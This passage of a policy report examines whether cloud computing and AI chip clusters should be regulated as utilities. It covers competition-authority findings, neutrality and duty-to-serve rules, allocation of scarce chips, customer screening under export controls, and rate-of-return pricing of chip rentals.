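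A third ground for regulation is *unequal bargaining power*, which applies to some cloud customers far more than others. A hospital that has spent ten years building its records system on Microsoft's software can't credibly threaten to leave, whereas Anthropic can because it rents from Google and Amazon and has large orders with Nscale and Lambda.

Sitaraman and Narechania give *destructive competition* as another reason for regulation. It ruined rival railways, as it did the early electricity companies, and it may bankrupt some indebted neoclouds. But a bankrupt neocloud's chips would still work, and a new owner could buy them cheaply and rent them out for less. Restricting entry to prevent such bankruptcies would mostly protect the companies that have already built clusters.

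### The case for regulation

Ramzanali gives the most detailed account of the market's faults. The first of the five is concentration. The three hyperscalers had about two-thirds of the world market in Ramzanali's figures and have 61 per cent now. The three largest American banks have 35 per cent of their market, the three largest airlines 63 per cent and the three largest broadband companies 68 per cent. This comparison doesn't help the case for utility regulation much, because American airlines have set their own fares since deregulation in 1978 and no federal regulator sets broadband prices.

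The second fault is vertical integration. Microsoft invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic. Google's parent company, Alphabet, held 14 per cent of Anthropic. All three cloud companies also develop their own models. An AI start-up may therefore rent chips from a company that competes with it and owns part of its largest rival.

Third, these companies can use one product to sell another. Ramzanali cites a report that Amazon would let WarnerMedia put HBO Max on Fire TV devices only if WarnerMedia extended its contract with Amazon's cloud.

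The fourth fault is secret pricing. Large customers negotiate private discounts in return for promising to spend a certain amount, and start-ups receive free credits, so outsiders cannot tell what anyone pays. Fifth, switching is expensive. A customer that leaves must retrain staff and rewrite software, and has often had to pay an *egress fee* to move its data out, although providers charge nothing to bring data in.

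Nie and colleagues argue that computing power is more suitable for utility regulation than a search engine or a social network, because it is easy to measure and much the same for every customer. These features may make regulation easier, but they would also make competition easier, because customers can compare and replace a standard product. Customers find it hardest to leave specialised databases and software tools, which are the services least similar to a utility such as electricity.

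The Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons*, published in May 2025, puts more weight on resilience. The institute, an American group that campaigns against monopolies, wants a dedicated regulator to audit and stress-test the largest providers. The paper's main example, the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, is a poor one because it began with a faulty update to security software on Windows computers. The Amazon failure of 20 October 2025 is better evidence because a fault in the company's Virginia data centres disrupted banks, apps and government websites in several countries. A regulator could require back-up arrangements, as bank regulators do, without controlling prices.

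### What competition authorities found

The CMA has published the most thorough evidence. British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and spending had grown by nearly 30 per cent a year since 2020. Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in Britain and the European Economic Area, while Google had 5 to 10 per cent. Fewer than 1 per cent of customers changed provider in a year.

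The CMA also found that Amazon and Microsoft had earned returns "substantially above their cost of capital" for several years. The method compares two percentages:

return on capital employed = annual operating profit ÷ capital invested in the business

cost of capital = the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require for the risk

If a company earns 25 per cent on capital that costs it 10 per cent, rivals should enter the business and push the return down. When high returns last for many years, something is probably keeping rivals out.

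This is good evidence, with two weaknesses. First, when a company couldn't separate out its public cloud, the CMA used the narrowest business unit that included it, so profits from other products may have affected the result. Microsoft, for example, had no figure for Azure's operating profit alone, according to the CMA's *Appendix E*. Second, the figures run only to the 2023–24 financial year, before most of the spending on AI data centres. Even a company with Google's resources needed a long time to catch up, as its cloud business reported its first profit in 2023, fifteen years after it started.

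To illustrate what more competition might be worth, the CMA calculated that if prices were 5 per cent too high, British customers would be overpaying by about £500 million a year. It did not claim to have measured an overcharge of that size.

The CMA disagreed with the campaigners about discounts. It concluded that rivals could profitably compete against committed-spend agreements, and that free credits were not currently harming competition, though they might if they grew. France's competition authority had been more worried in June 2023. It said credits reach customers "at a time when they are making long-term structural choices", as Ramzanali quotes it, and that small providers can't match the credits. It also reported that the three hyperscalers had taken 80 per cent of the growth in French spending on public cloud infrastructure and applications in 2021. Amazon had 46 per cent of French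 revenue from infrastructure and platform services, and Microsoft had 17 per cent.

The clearest harm the CMA found came from Microsoft's software licences. Amazon and Google sometimes pay more for Microsoft products such as Windows Server than Microsoft charges some of its own cloud customers, and they pass at least part of the cost on to their customers.

According to Ramzanali, a US Federal Trade Commission staff report on AI partnerships, published in January 2025, found that the hyperscalers' deals with OpenAI and Anthropic gave the hyperscalers shares of revenue, rights of control or exclusivity, and commitments from the developers to spend money on their clouds. It also found that partners received better prices. *How To Promote Greater Competition for Cloud Computing* (Levine, 2025) notes that two of the five commissioners objected to parts of the report they thought speculative.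 The report shows how a cloud company could favour its partners, but not how often this happens or how much it harms everyone else.

The CMA's findings of market power and lock-in concern the general cloud, not the market for large AI clusters. Campaigners for AI regulation tend to overlook this distinction. The CMA considered AI chips separately and decided that they were not yet significantly changing competition in cloud infrastructure, because ordinary servers can't replace them and only a few customers, mostly AI developers, rented them.

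The investigation ended by recommending that the CMA's board consider designating Amazon and Microsoft under a law that lets the CMA write specific rules for powerful digital companies. In *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), published on 31 March, the CMA instead relied on both companies' voluntary promises about egress fees and links to other clouds. It also announced a formal investigation of Microsoft's business software, and in October it proposed to designate that business. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) sets a deadline of 13 February 2027 for the final ruling.

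*UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October AWS and Microsoft had dropped fees for customers who leave and connected their data centres directly to Google's. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has not ruled out a full cloud investigation. It still wants customers to be able to manage logins and move systems across clouds more easily. On 19 November it asked software developers for evidence on both subjects, according to the CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026).

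Opponents of regulation can fairly say that the authority with the best evidence has not seen a need for anything like a utility regulator. Kip Meek, who chaired the original investigation, called the March decision "perfectly sensible" in The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*. But the board was deciding which cases to take first, and the government had instructed it to support growth. It did not withdraw the finding of market power. An executive at Civo, a smaller provider, told The Stack that voluntary commitments are hard to enforce.

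### The case against regulation

Opponents of utility regulation point out that several very rich companies compete for the same customers. *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments*, from the law firm Steptoe, notes that the cloud has no sole supplier. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage market share and adding the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Levine, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calculates a score of 1,542 for the cloud. Under American merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. The latest worldwide shares from Synergy Research Group give a score of about 1,350, down over the past year as Amazon lost share to Google.

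A worldwide figure makes the market look more competitive than it is, though, because it includes Alibaba and other Chinese suppliers that a British hospital is unlikely to use. Even at the bottom of the CMA's ranges, the shares of Amazon, Microsoft and Google in basic infrastructure produce a concentration score of 1,825.

ICLE, the International Center for Law & Economics, objected to the CMA's provisional findings of January 2025. It argued that a few companies may lead a market because they are better at the job. It cited research by the economist Sharat Ganapati, who found that rising concentration in American industries from 1972 to 2012 coincided with higher productivity. ICLE also argued that high profits repay years of risky investment and attract challengers. It thinks that comparing returns with the cost of capital suits water companies better than a business that changes as quickly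 as cloud computing.

The argument is reasonable for a company that has just invented something. But Amazon has sold cloud services since 2006, and the CMA examined returns over periods of up to ten years where it had the data, which is a long time for a temporary advantage. ICLE also relies on the theory of *contestable markets*, in which the threat of entry keeps prices low. The theory holds only if a newcomer can leave again without losing much money, and the CMA found that the investment is largely sunk. AI chips fit the theory somewhat better than the rest of the cloud, because an owner can sell them or rent them to a different developer.

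The two sides cite different evidence on whether cloud customers are locked in. ICLE refers to a survey in which 70 per cent of customers used more than one provider, and Levine puts the share above 80 per cent, while the CMA found that hardly anyone switches. Both can be true, because a company that runs everything on Amazon except one Google database counts as using two clouds. The CMA also found that even large customers who use several providers give most of their money to one. Its finding on switching matters more, because the risk of losing the main contract is what disciplines a provider.

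The opponents have a stronger case with AI clusters. Loizeau reports that standard designs and factory-built parts have cut construction time from two years or more to about one, and that AI data centres can go wherever power is cheap, because training doesn't have to happen near users. A newcomer no longer needs twenty years of experience in building clouds. But neoclouds' lower building costs give them only a limited advantage, because most of the money goes on chips. If the facility is a quarter of the total cost, halving its cost saves an eighth of the total. Google and Amazon can save on chips by using their own designs.

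Some of the new capacity also goes to the incumbents. Microsoft provided 62 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. A neocloud that rents most of its chips to Microsoft adds to the supply of computing, but it doesn't give Microsoft's customers another supplier. The orders from Anthropic are better evidence of independent competition, if Nscale and Lambda can fill them.

Chip rental prices are probably the best test of whether the market is competitive. An H100 chip cost around $8 an hour to rent during the shortage of 2023, and between $2 and $3 by the middle of 2025. In June 2025 Amazon cut its price by up to 44 per cent. An owner might spend $45,000 on an H100, including its share of the network and building. If the chip is rented out 80 per cent of the time for four years, that spending works out to about $1.60 per rented hour, plus 12 cents for electricity. Interest and staff cost extra.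 By 2025 prices had fallen much closer to cost, which suggests real competition.

Some of the fall was due to age, since even a monopolist would have to charge less for an old chip once faster ones existed. But prices also rise. In January 2026 Amazon raised the price of reserved blocks of the newer H200 by about 15 per cent. ICLE describes a dramatic drop in cloud prices, while Levine, on the same side of the debate, concedes that they have risen with demand. The CMA found that some prices across the cloud as a whole had gone up and others down. Still, the reported drop in B300 rents after the November 2026 export rule suggests that AI chip rents respond quickly to demand. A seller with firm control over prices would have had less reason to cut them.

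Opponents also say that the shortages start higher up the supply chain, so regulating cloud providers would not address their cause. Sitaraman and Narechania themselves put Nvidia's share of the market for AI graphics chips at 80 to 95 per cent, and note that only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines needed to manufacture the most advanced chips. Levine sees grid connections as the largest cost barrier for new data centres, and would speed them up instead of regulating clouds. If chips and power are scarce, forcing Amazon to charge less would not increase the supply of either. More customers would have to wait, and Amazon would still have to decide whom to serve first.

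### Which problems justify which rules

Judged separately, the two markets need rather different treatment:

| Problem | General cloud services | Large AI clusters | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural monopoly | Unlikely, despite economies of scale | Very unlikely | No protected territory or exclusive franchise |
| Lasting market power | Well supported in Britain | Unproven | Specific rules for Amazon and Microsoft |
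| Cost of switching | Serious | Moderate | Lower exit fees and common standards |
| Provider competes with its customers | Moderate | Serious | Equal treatment, or separate ownership |
| Tied products | Serious for Microsoft software | Little evidence so far | Fair licence terms |
| Private discounts and credits | Hard to see, no present harm shown | A way to favour partners | Reporting of prices to a regulator |
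| Shortage | Occasional | Severe at times | More chips and power, and fair allocation |

Large AI developers can switch cloud providers more easily than small businesses can, because they already employ engineers who can move their software from one Nvidia cluster to another. Moving to Google's or Amazon's own chips takes more work, and a contract lasting several years can make it harder to leave than any technical obstacle does. But developers negotiate those contracts in advance with several bidders, while small businesses usually learn what leaving costs only after they have moved to a provider.

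Conflicts of interest are the most convincing reason to regulate access to AI clusters. They can arise without a monopoly and persist even when average prices fall. Suppose the price of renting chips halves, but a large cloud provider delivers a new cluster to its partner in March and to the partner's rival in September. The rival pays a fair price but still loses six months, and ordinary competition law may offer it no remedy.

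The case for setting prices is much weaker. A regulator would need to show that AI providers can keep prices well above cost, and the rental figures suggest they can't. That could change if lenders stopped financing neoclouds and the hyperscalers bought their data centres. Developers would then have far fewer providers to choose from, and the profits that the CMA found in the general cloud might spread to AI computing. Governments would struggle to notice in time, because large contracts are private and published prices apply mainly to small customers. Requiring the biggest providers to report contract prices confidentially would cost little and give a regulator better evidence than market shares.

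The two sides agree that governments should change how they buy computing, which they can do without creating a regulator. The Open Markets Institute wants governments to move some of their own spending away from the three dominant companies. Levine recommends making it easier for newcomers to win federal contracts, perhaps by requiring that large contracts work across several clouds. Smaller British providers complain that the state doesn't always put contracts out to fair competition, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation*.

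Better purchasing would do little for a university laboratory or a new AI company that needs 5,000 chips during a shortage. Such customers have money, but too little to matter to a provider that can rent the same chips to OpenAI for five years. Their problem is getting served at all, which the old common-carrier rules addressed more directly than price control did.

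## A duty to serve everyone, and the power to refuse

Lawyers use the term *neutrality* for two of the common carrier's old duties. A carrier must serve everyone unless it has a good reason to refuse, and it must not charge one customer more than another, or give one worse service, when both want much the same thing. Neither duty works well alone, because a cloud provider that only had to serve everyone could quote a start-up ten times the usual price, and one that only had to treat its customers alike could still choose whom to accept as a customer.

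American railways already had a duty to serve when the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 banned them from discriminating. The Communications Act of 1934 applied both requirements to telephone companies. Federal regulators later relied on it to stop broadband companies from blocking or slowing lawful traffic, until a court rejected that use of the Act in 2025.

### The Vanderbilt draft, clause by clause

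Under Ramzanali's sample bill, neutrality would mean that a cloud provider could not discriminate among "similarly situated users" in access, price or quality of service. Those users include the provider's own businesses, its partners and any company it has invested in, so Microsoft could not favor OpenAI over a comparable outsider.

The bill doesn't define "similarly situated". Two companies that each want 1,000 H100s for a year in the same building clearly qualify. A university that wants 1,000 for a month and a developer that wants 100,000 for five years probably don't, because the long order is less risky for the provider. Courts would have to decide which differences count, and each one they accepted would weaken the rule.

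Ramzanali's summary says the rule protects customers who seek "lawful and reasonable use", but the bill omits those words. Including them would help a provider justify refusing a customer whose use was illegal or an order too big for its data centre. The bill also lacks a separate duty to serve, so a provider could turn away every university unless a court decided that universities were similarly situated to customers it accepted.

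Next comes a list of banned practices:

- discounts for volume or committed spending, and free credits or trials
- bundles that combine cloud services with unrelated products
- favouring an affiliate when supply is short
- fees for moving data out, and obstacles to portability or links with other clouds
- using private information about customers' activity to guide the provider's other businesses

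A provider also can't require a customer to accept any of these as a condition of access. The ban on favouring affiliates directly addresses the conflict of interest that is the best argument for neutrality. The ban on discounts is harder to defend. Neoclouds borrow against long commitments, and a customer that commits to paying for five years will expect a lower price in return. Banning free credits would hurt the start-ups and universities that neutrality is supposed to help. It would be better to let providers offer discounts as long as anyone who makes the same commitment gets the same terms.

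Finally, the bill would require providers to publish their prices and their policies on denying service and on quality, including who gets priority. Published prices let small customers see what others pay, but they also let the three dominant sellers match each other's prices. A published refusal policy is useful only if the law limits what it may contain, and the bill doesn't. The bill also sets no minimum size for providers, so a neocloud with one small cluster would have the same duties as Amazon.

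### Sharing out 10,000 chips

A duty to serve doesn't determine whose requests a provider should leave unmet in a shortage. Suppose a provider has 10,000 free chips, and a large AI developer requests 20,000, a start-up 4,000 and a university 1,000.

| Rule | Large developer | Start-up | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue, developer first | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Queue, developer last | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
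| Proportional shares | 8,000 | 1,600 | 400 |
| Equal shares, up to each request | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Auction | 9,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Priority list: university, start-up, developer | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Priority list: university, developer, start-up | 9,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

A queue is easy to run and audit. But large developers plan years ahead and can afford to reserve early, so they will usually be at the front.

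Under proportional shares, everyone gets 40 per cent of what they asked for. A training run that the start-up expected to finish in 90 days would take about 225. The rule also rewards exaggeration. If the developer claims to need 40,000 chips, its share rises to 8,889 and the start-up's falls to 889. The provider can discourage this by making customers pay for all the chips they request if those chips become available.

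Under equal shares, the provider would first offer each customer 3,333 chips. The university needs only 1,000, so the others divide the rest, and the start-up takes only 4,000. A developer could cheat by ordering through several subsidiaries. To prevent that, the provider would need the same ownership checks that security rules require.

In an auction, the developer might bid $4 per chip-hour for the 9,000 chips it needs most and $2.50 for the others, while the start-up bids $3 and the university $2. The highest bids win, and every winner pays the highest losing bid, which here is $3. If the usual price is $2.50, the provider earns an extra $120,000 a day from the shortage, so it has little reason to end the shortage. An auction is also unfair if the provider's own AI laboratory takes part, because whatever the laboratory pays stays inside the company.

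The result of a public-interest list depends on who writes it. A government that wants more competition might put the start-up second, while one worried about foreign rivals might put its leading developer second and leave the start-up with nothing.

The Vanderbilt draft bars providers from favouring their affiliates but doesn't specify which of these methods to use. Sitaraman and Narechania expect scarcity to force providers to prioritise some customers, and fear that providers will favour their own businesses and the most profitable customers. A reasonable compromise would reserve a fifth of new capacity for small orders and allocate the rest through a queue that requires deposits. In the example, the university would get all 1,000 chips it ordered, the start-up at least 1,000, and the developer up to 8,000.

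A provider could still avoid any such rule by selling all its capacity years in advance. Since 1980 American railways have been able to sign private contracts that fall outside their common-carrier duty, but for farm goods the law generally stops them from committing more than 40 per cent of their cars of any major type to such contracts. A cloud rule would need a similar limit on how much capacity providers could sell in advance.

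Private companies already ration AI chips. In July 2026 Nvidia announced a programme to help cloud companies buy its chips in return for a share of their revenue, saying that new AI companies had limited access to computing. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* cites reports that Nvidia told some of those clouds they could rent the chips only to customers it approved. The Next Web (2026) adds that Nvidia preferred to spread capacity across several smaller AI firms.

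If the reports are right, Nvidia kept a priority list that favoured small customers. Many supporters of neutrality would like that result, but Nvidia published no criteria, and rejected customers had no one to appeal to. The Vanderbilt draft might cover Nvidia, because it defines providers to include anyone able to affect a cloud company's strategic decisions.

### How older industries combined the two duties

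Access controls oblige providers to treat some customers differently. Suppose an American neocloud has a data centre in Japan and rents 100 H100s there to each of seven start-ups with Chinese parents. The chips total about 11.1 million TPP, just under the November 2026 export limit. An eighth, identical start-up would raise the total to about 12.7 million, over the limit, so the neocloud would need a licence to serve it.

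The Vanderbilt draft leaves other laws in force, so the export rule would prevail. But the draft also lets customers sue for three times their losses, unless they are controlled by foreign adversaries. The Chinese-owned start-up therefore couldn't sue, but a Singaporean company could if the neocloud refused to serve it after wrongly suspecting that it had a Chinese parent.

Railways have long had to serve customers they would rather refuse. *Common Carrier Obligation of Railroads* (2008), a notice from the US rail regulator, the Surface Transportation Board, states that a railway can't refuse a shipper's reasonable request merely because it is inconvenient or unprofitable. The hardest cases involve cargo that is poisonous to inhale, such as chlorine, because one bad leak could kill many people and ruin the railway.

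AAR's *Hazmat Common Carrier Obligation Fact Sheet* (2023), from the American railways' trade association, argues that railways bear most of the risk even for cargo they would have declined, but it doesn't ask to end the duty to carry such cargo. Union Pacific tried to shift some of that risk by making shippers of toxic cargo cover all liabilities that were not the railway's fault, but the regulator refused to allow this, as Chemical Facility Security News (2013) reported.

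The arrangement works because the railway doesn't have to decide how dangerous a cargo is. Government safety agencies write the rules for tank cars and handling, and a railway must generally carry the cargo of a shipper who follows them. In 1979 a federal appeals court applied this principle even to radioactive material. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025), which opposes utility-style rules for the cloud, notes that railways and shippers still dispute the extreme cases.

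A cloud law could divide responsibility the same way. If a government agency had cleared a customer, the provider would have to serve it and would not be to blame if the agency was wrong. This would be harder to do for AI, because standards for a safe training run are less settled than those for chlorine tanks, whose failures engineers understand well.

Banks have almost the opposite incentives. They face heavy penalties for serving a money launderer but seldom any for turning away an honest customer, so they have good reason to close doubtful accounts. American critics call this *debanking*. For years, bank examiners could also object to a customer because of "reputation risk", the chance of bad publicity. Goodwin's *FDIC and OCC Issue Final Rule Prohibiting Use of Reputation Risk* (2026) explains that supervision was inconsistent because the agencies never made clear which customers posed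 this risk.

In April, the OCC (2026), which regulates national banks, and another agency issued a rule that bars their officials from encouraging banks to close accounts because of customers' opinions or lawful but unpopular business. The consumer group Public Citizen objected that the proposed rule rested on a faulty premise. The rule restrains only the regulators, so a bank that fears bad publicity can still choose to close an account. Spencer Fane's *The Debanking Minefield* (2026) describes a growing number of proposed state laws on fair access to banking.

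Cloud regulators could easily repeat the examiners' mistake. If an inspector can criticise a provider for having "risky" customers without defining the term, the provider will drop anyone who looks unusual.

Telephone companies set out their conditions of service in a *tariff*, a public schedule that they filed with a regulator and applied to every customer. Some of those conditions protected the company more than the network. AT&T's tariff barred customers from attaching equipment it had not supplied, and the company applied the rule to the Hush-A-Phone, a plastic cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep calls private. A court overturned that ban in 1956. A cloud provider might likewise claim that security requires every customer to use the provider's own monitoring software, and a regulator should ask for evidence.

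The federal Wire Act of 1961 is a better model. If police tell a telephone company in writing that a line is serving illegal gambling, the company must disconnect it after giving the subscriber reasonable notice. The subscriber can ask a court or agency to restore the line, and the company is not liable for damages for obeying the police.

### When a provider cuts off an existing customer

Amazon's contract gave the social network Parler much less protection in January 2021. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) describes the dispute. On 9 January, three days after the riot at the US Capitol, Amazon told Parler that it would suspend all cloud services the following night. Parler said it had 15 million user accounts and acknowledged a backlog of about 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence.

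Parler argued that it should have had 30 days to fix any breach. But another clause in the contract let Amazon immediately suspend a customer in breach, and Parler didn't deny that its users' posts broke Amazon's rules. Those rules also banned anything "otherwise objectionable", which could cover almost any controversial website.

Parler also argued, in its competition claim, that Amazon had treated it worse than Twitter, but the judge found that the two were "not similarly situated" because Amazon did not host Twitter's main service. She refused to order Amazon to restore Parler, though O'Brien notes in *Amazon doesn't have to restore Parler web service, judge says* that she did not dismiss Parler's underlying claims.

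Nie and colleagues cite Amazon's refusal to host Parler as proof that private companies shouldn't make such decisions alone. That is a fair objection to Amazon's power, but a ban on discrimination probably wouldn't have protected Parler. Under a fuller duty to serve, Amazon would have had to rely on a specific rule against inciting violence and defend its decision at a prompt hearing. Given the riot, a regulator might well have allowed an emergency suspension.

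Nie and colleagues also object to Google and Amazon stopping the messaging app Signal from disguising its traffic to evade censorship. A duty to serve lawful customers wouldn't help much here, because a provider could ban that technique for all its customers without discriminating. It wouldn't help much in China either, because the government's censorship rules are law there.

In May 2026, in a dispute unrelated to speech, Google Cloud suspended Railway, a company that runs software for other developers. Khanduri and De Arkland write in Railway's account of the incident that Google suspended it by mistake, in an automated action that affected many accounts, and did not contact customers individually. Hale (2026), in *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning*, reports that Railway regained access to its account within minutes. Railway still needed more than nine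 hours to resolve the disruption. Google issued no public explanation for the suspension, according to InfoQ (2026).

No appeal could have been fast enough to help Railway. A warning would have helped, and so would a rule requiring a person to approve any automated suspension of a large customer.

### What a cloud rule would need

A law that combined neutrality with access controls would first have to list the grounds for refusal. These could include a legal prohibition, a failed identity check, unpaid bills, a technical threat to other customers, specific evidence of a crime, and a shortage handled under the published allocation rule. A provider could not refuse customers because of bad publicity or because they compete with it.

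A customer should get written reasons and, for an ordinary breach, time to fix it. The 30 days that Parler thought it had would be reasonable. If delay would be dangerous, the provider could suspend service at once and report the decision to the regulator. Investigations sometimes require secrecy (a bank, for example, can't tell customers that it has reported them). In such cases, the provider could give its full reasons to the regulator and a shorter explanation to the customer.

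Appeals would have to be fast, because keeping 10,000 chips idle at $2.50 per chip-hour costs $600,000 a day, or $8.4 million over a two-week appeal. Letting an existing customer keep working under closer monitoring would usually be better than leaving the chips idle. A new customer could keep its place in the queue while the provider briefly rented the chips to someone else.

The law also has to balance the penalties for the two possible mistakes. Let p be the chance that a customer is a front for a banned company, S the provider's loss from serving a front, and L its loss from refusing an honest customer. A provider that only wants to minimise its expected loss will refuse when

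p × S > (1 − p) × L, or equivalently p > L ÷ (L + S)

Suppose S is $100 million and L is $5 million in lost profit. The provider will refuse anyone with more than about a 5 per cent chance of being a front, so it will turn away many honest customers. If a wrongly refused customer could collect $60 million in triple damages, L would rise to $65 million and the cut-off to 39 per cent, so the provider would accept a customer with a one-in-three chance of being a front.

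Protecting good-faith refusals would remove the large damages, but complete immunity would bring back the overcautious 5 per cent cut-off. A sensible compromise would protect a provider from damages if it relied on a listed ground, followed the procedure, kept its evidence and had not served an affiliate in the same position. If the refusal turned out to be wrong, the provider would still have to serve the customer.

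### Would utility status help access control?

A utility licence could give the government the clear authority it lacks today to make cloud providers check their American customers. Sitaraman and Narechania suggest that a cloud licence could require both customer checks and fair access. A regulator could then enforce the checks, for customers of any nationality, by fining the provider or suspending its licence.

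A neutrality rule would also produce useful records. To prove it shared out chips fairly, a provider would have to record who asked for them, who received them and why it refused the others. An investigator looking for an undeclared training run would want much the same information, including the names of customers who tried one provider after another.

Under the Vanderbilt draft, the regulator would have to supervise every small neocloud as well as the giants, so the draft lacks another supposed advantage of utility regulation, which is having fewer companies to supervise. A traditional utility with an exclusive territory would offer that advantage, but neither Ramzanali nor Nie and colleagues propose one, and the economics of the cloud don't justify it.

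A presumption that providers must serve every customer makes refusals harder to defend. The evidence against a suspicious customer is often circumstantial, such as unclear ownership or computing use that doesn't match what the customer declared. A large developer could afford to contest every such refusal, and the provider might decide that serving the developer was less trouble.

A duty to serve would also let more customers rent large clusters. The supply of chips wouldn't grow, so in a shortage the biggest developers would get fewer. That might slow the most advanced projects a little while helping more companies come close to matching them. People who worry mainly about the leading laboratories may welcome this, but those concerned about careless or malicious newcomers will not.

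Large developers could also avoid the rules by building their own clusters, which the Vanderbilt draft exempts, so the government would still need a register of clusters.

Utility status would probably strengthen access control overall, because new legal authority over domestic customers and better records would outweigh the occasional lost appeal. But this depends on the law keeping a refusal on security grounds in force until the appeal is decided. The Vanderbilt draft has no such rule, so a provider facing triple damages might keep serving a suspicious customer during the appeal.

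## Setting the price of computing power

A duty to serve doesn't specify a fair price. American electricity regulators have been setting prices for more than a century. Under *rate-of-return regulation*, they add up a company's costs, allow it a return on its investment and spread the total over its customers' bills. This method suits power lines, which last for decades and serve customers who can't switch providers. It suits AI chips less well, because they lose value within a few years and their users can often rent elsewhere.

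### The formula

The regulator first decides how much revenue the company may collect in a year:

allowed revenue = operating cost + depreciation + (allowed return × rate base)

Operating cost covers electricity, staff and repairs, and customers repay it without a mark-up. Depreciation is the part of the original investment that the regulator counts as used up that year. The *rate base* is the investment that remains after depreciation, and the allowed return on it pays the company's lenders and shareholders. Finally, the regulator divides the allowed revenue by the amount of service sold to get the price, as American Affairs' *How Will Data Centers Pay for Power?* describes.

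A hypothetical company has 10,000 AI chips that cost $50,000 each, including a share of the building's cost. It spends $50 million a year on operations, and the regulator allows a return of 9.5 per cent. If customers use the chips 80 per cent of the time, the company sells 70.1 million chip-hours a year.

| First year | Chips last five years | Chips last three years |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cost | $50.0 million | $50.0 million |
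| Depreciation | $100.0 million | $166.7 million |
| Return (9.5% of $500 million) | $47.5 million | $47.5 million |
| Allowed revenue | $197.5 million | $264.2 million |
| Price per chip-hour | $2.82 | $3.77 |

The price falls each year as the rate base shrinks, reaching $2.28 in the fifth year if the chips last that long.

A return of 9.5 per cent is close to what American regulators allow an electricity company's shareholders. Electricity companies borrow the rest of their capital at lower rates, 5 to 6 per cent in 2026 according to American Affairs. A cloud company with no captive customers is a riskier borrower. CoreWeave agreed to pay 9.25 per cent on notes it sold in May 2025, so a return of 9.5 per cent on all capital, debt included, may be about right for a neocloud and too generous for Google.

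### How regulated prices compare with the market

New clusters cost more than this example assumes. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Jensen Huang's October estimate that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion, or $50 million per megawatt. If operating costs are again a tenth of the investment, which is only a rough guess, the formula gives a first-year price of $19.8 million per megawatt for chips that last five years and $26.4 million for chips that last three.

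Cape Fear Advisors also collected what customers pay, and found that the price depends heavily on how long they commit themselves:

| Length of commitment | Provider | Yearly price per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Three to six months | CoreWeave | about $40 million |
| Ninety days' notice after an initial period | SpaceX, to Anthropic and Google (HSBC estimate) | $22–50 million |
| Three years | IREN | over $20 million |
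| Five years | IREN, to Nvidia | $18.2–18.7 million |
| Five years | Nscale, average | $13.45 million |
| Five years | IREN, to Microsoft | $9.7 million |

A regulator using the five-year figure would halve the price of CoreWeave's shortest contracts. But all three five-year contracts are already priced below the regulated level. The comparison is rough, because the contracts cover different hardware and the price Nvidia pays is per megawatt of computing equipment alone. The formula also depreciates the building as fast as the chips. If the building is a quarter of the cost and lasts 20 years, the regulated price falls to about $17.9 million, still well above what Microsoft pays.

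Hourly rents compare with the regulated price in much the same way as the shortest contracts do. If each chip needs two kilowatts including cooling, a megawatt runs 500 chips, and the regulated price is about $5.60 per chip-hour at 80 per cent use. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the market price on 28 November at $9.52 for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300.

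Part of the $40 million gap is payment for risk rather than overcharging. The formula assumes that someone will pay for the chips throughout their lives, but a customer who signs for only three months may return them in a weak market. Some of the gap is probably also profit from the shortage, though a regulator would struggle to say how much.

### How long does a chip last?

The choice between a three-year and a five-year life changes the price in the first example by a third. A similar disagreement would hardly matter for a power line. Writing off a $500 million line over 35 years instead of 40 adds less than $2 million a year to customers' bills, while writing off $500 million of chips over three years instead of five adds $67 million a year.

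Companies disagree about how many years of useful life to assume for a server. In 2025 Amazon shortened its assumption for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. A chip may work for longer than that, but it is worth less once a rival can rent out a newer one that does the same job with less electricity. Owners would also have reasons to argue for either a longer or a shorter life. A longer life raises the profits a company reports to investors, because it charges less depreciation each year, while a shorter one would let it recover its spending from regulated customers sooner.

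If the regulator misjudges how long chips will stay useful, it can set the price far too low or prevent the owner from recovering the investment. Suppose the 10,000 chips in the example are H100s that began work at the end of 2023. If the regulator had assumed a five-year life, the price in their fourth year would be $2.41 an hour. If it had assumed three years, the owner would already have recovered the whole investment and could charge only for operating costs, which come to 71 cents an hour. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that customers of neoclouds were actually paying $2.74 in October. At 71 cents, demand would exceed supply, and whoever got the chips could resell the time for almost four times as much. The opposite mistake is worse for the owner. If the regulator assumes five years and nobody wants the chips after three,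 the owner still has $200 million of the investment to recover.

A regulator could write off more of the cost in the early years. One standard method writes off a third in the first year and a fifteenth in the fifth, which would lower the price from $3.77 to $1.23 over the five years. A falling price is closer to how chip rents usually behave, but the schedule is still a forecast. H100 rents, for example, fell steeply until mid-2025 but have since stayed between $2 and $3 an hour.

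Another difficulty is that utilities normally charge one price based on the average cost of all their equipment, old and new. In American electricity, new equipment now costs more than old, so American Affairs warns that existing customers will subsidise data centres that pay the ordinary rate. In computing, however, each new generation of chips has usually done more work per dollar. A regulated cloud company with a lot of old hardware would therefore have to charge more for the same work than a newcomer with only new chips, and its customers would leave.

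### A reward for building too much

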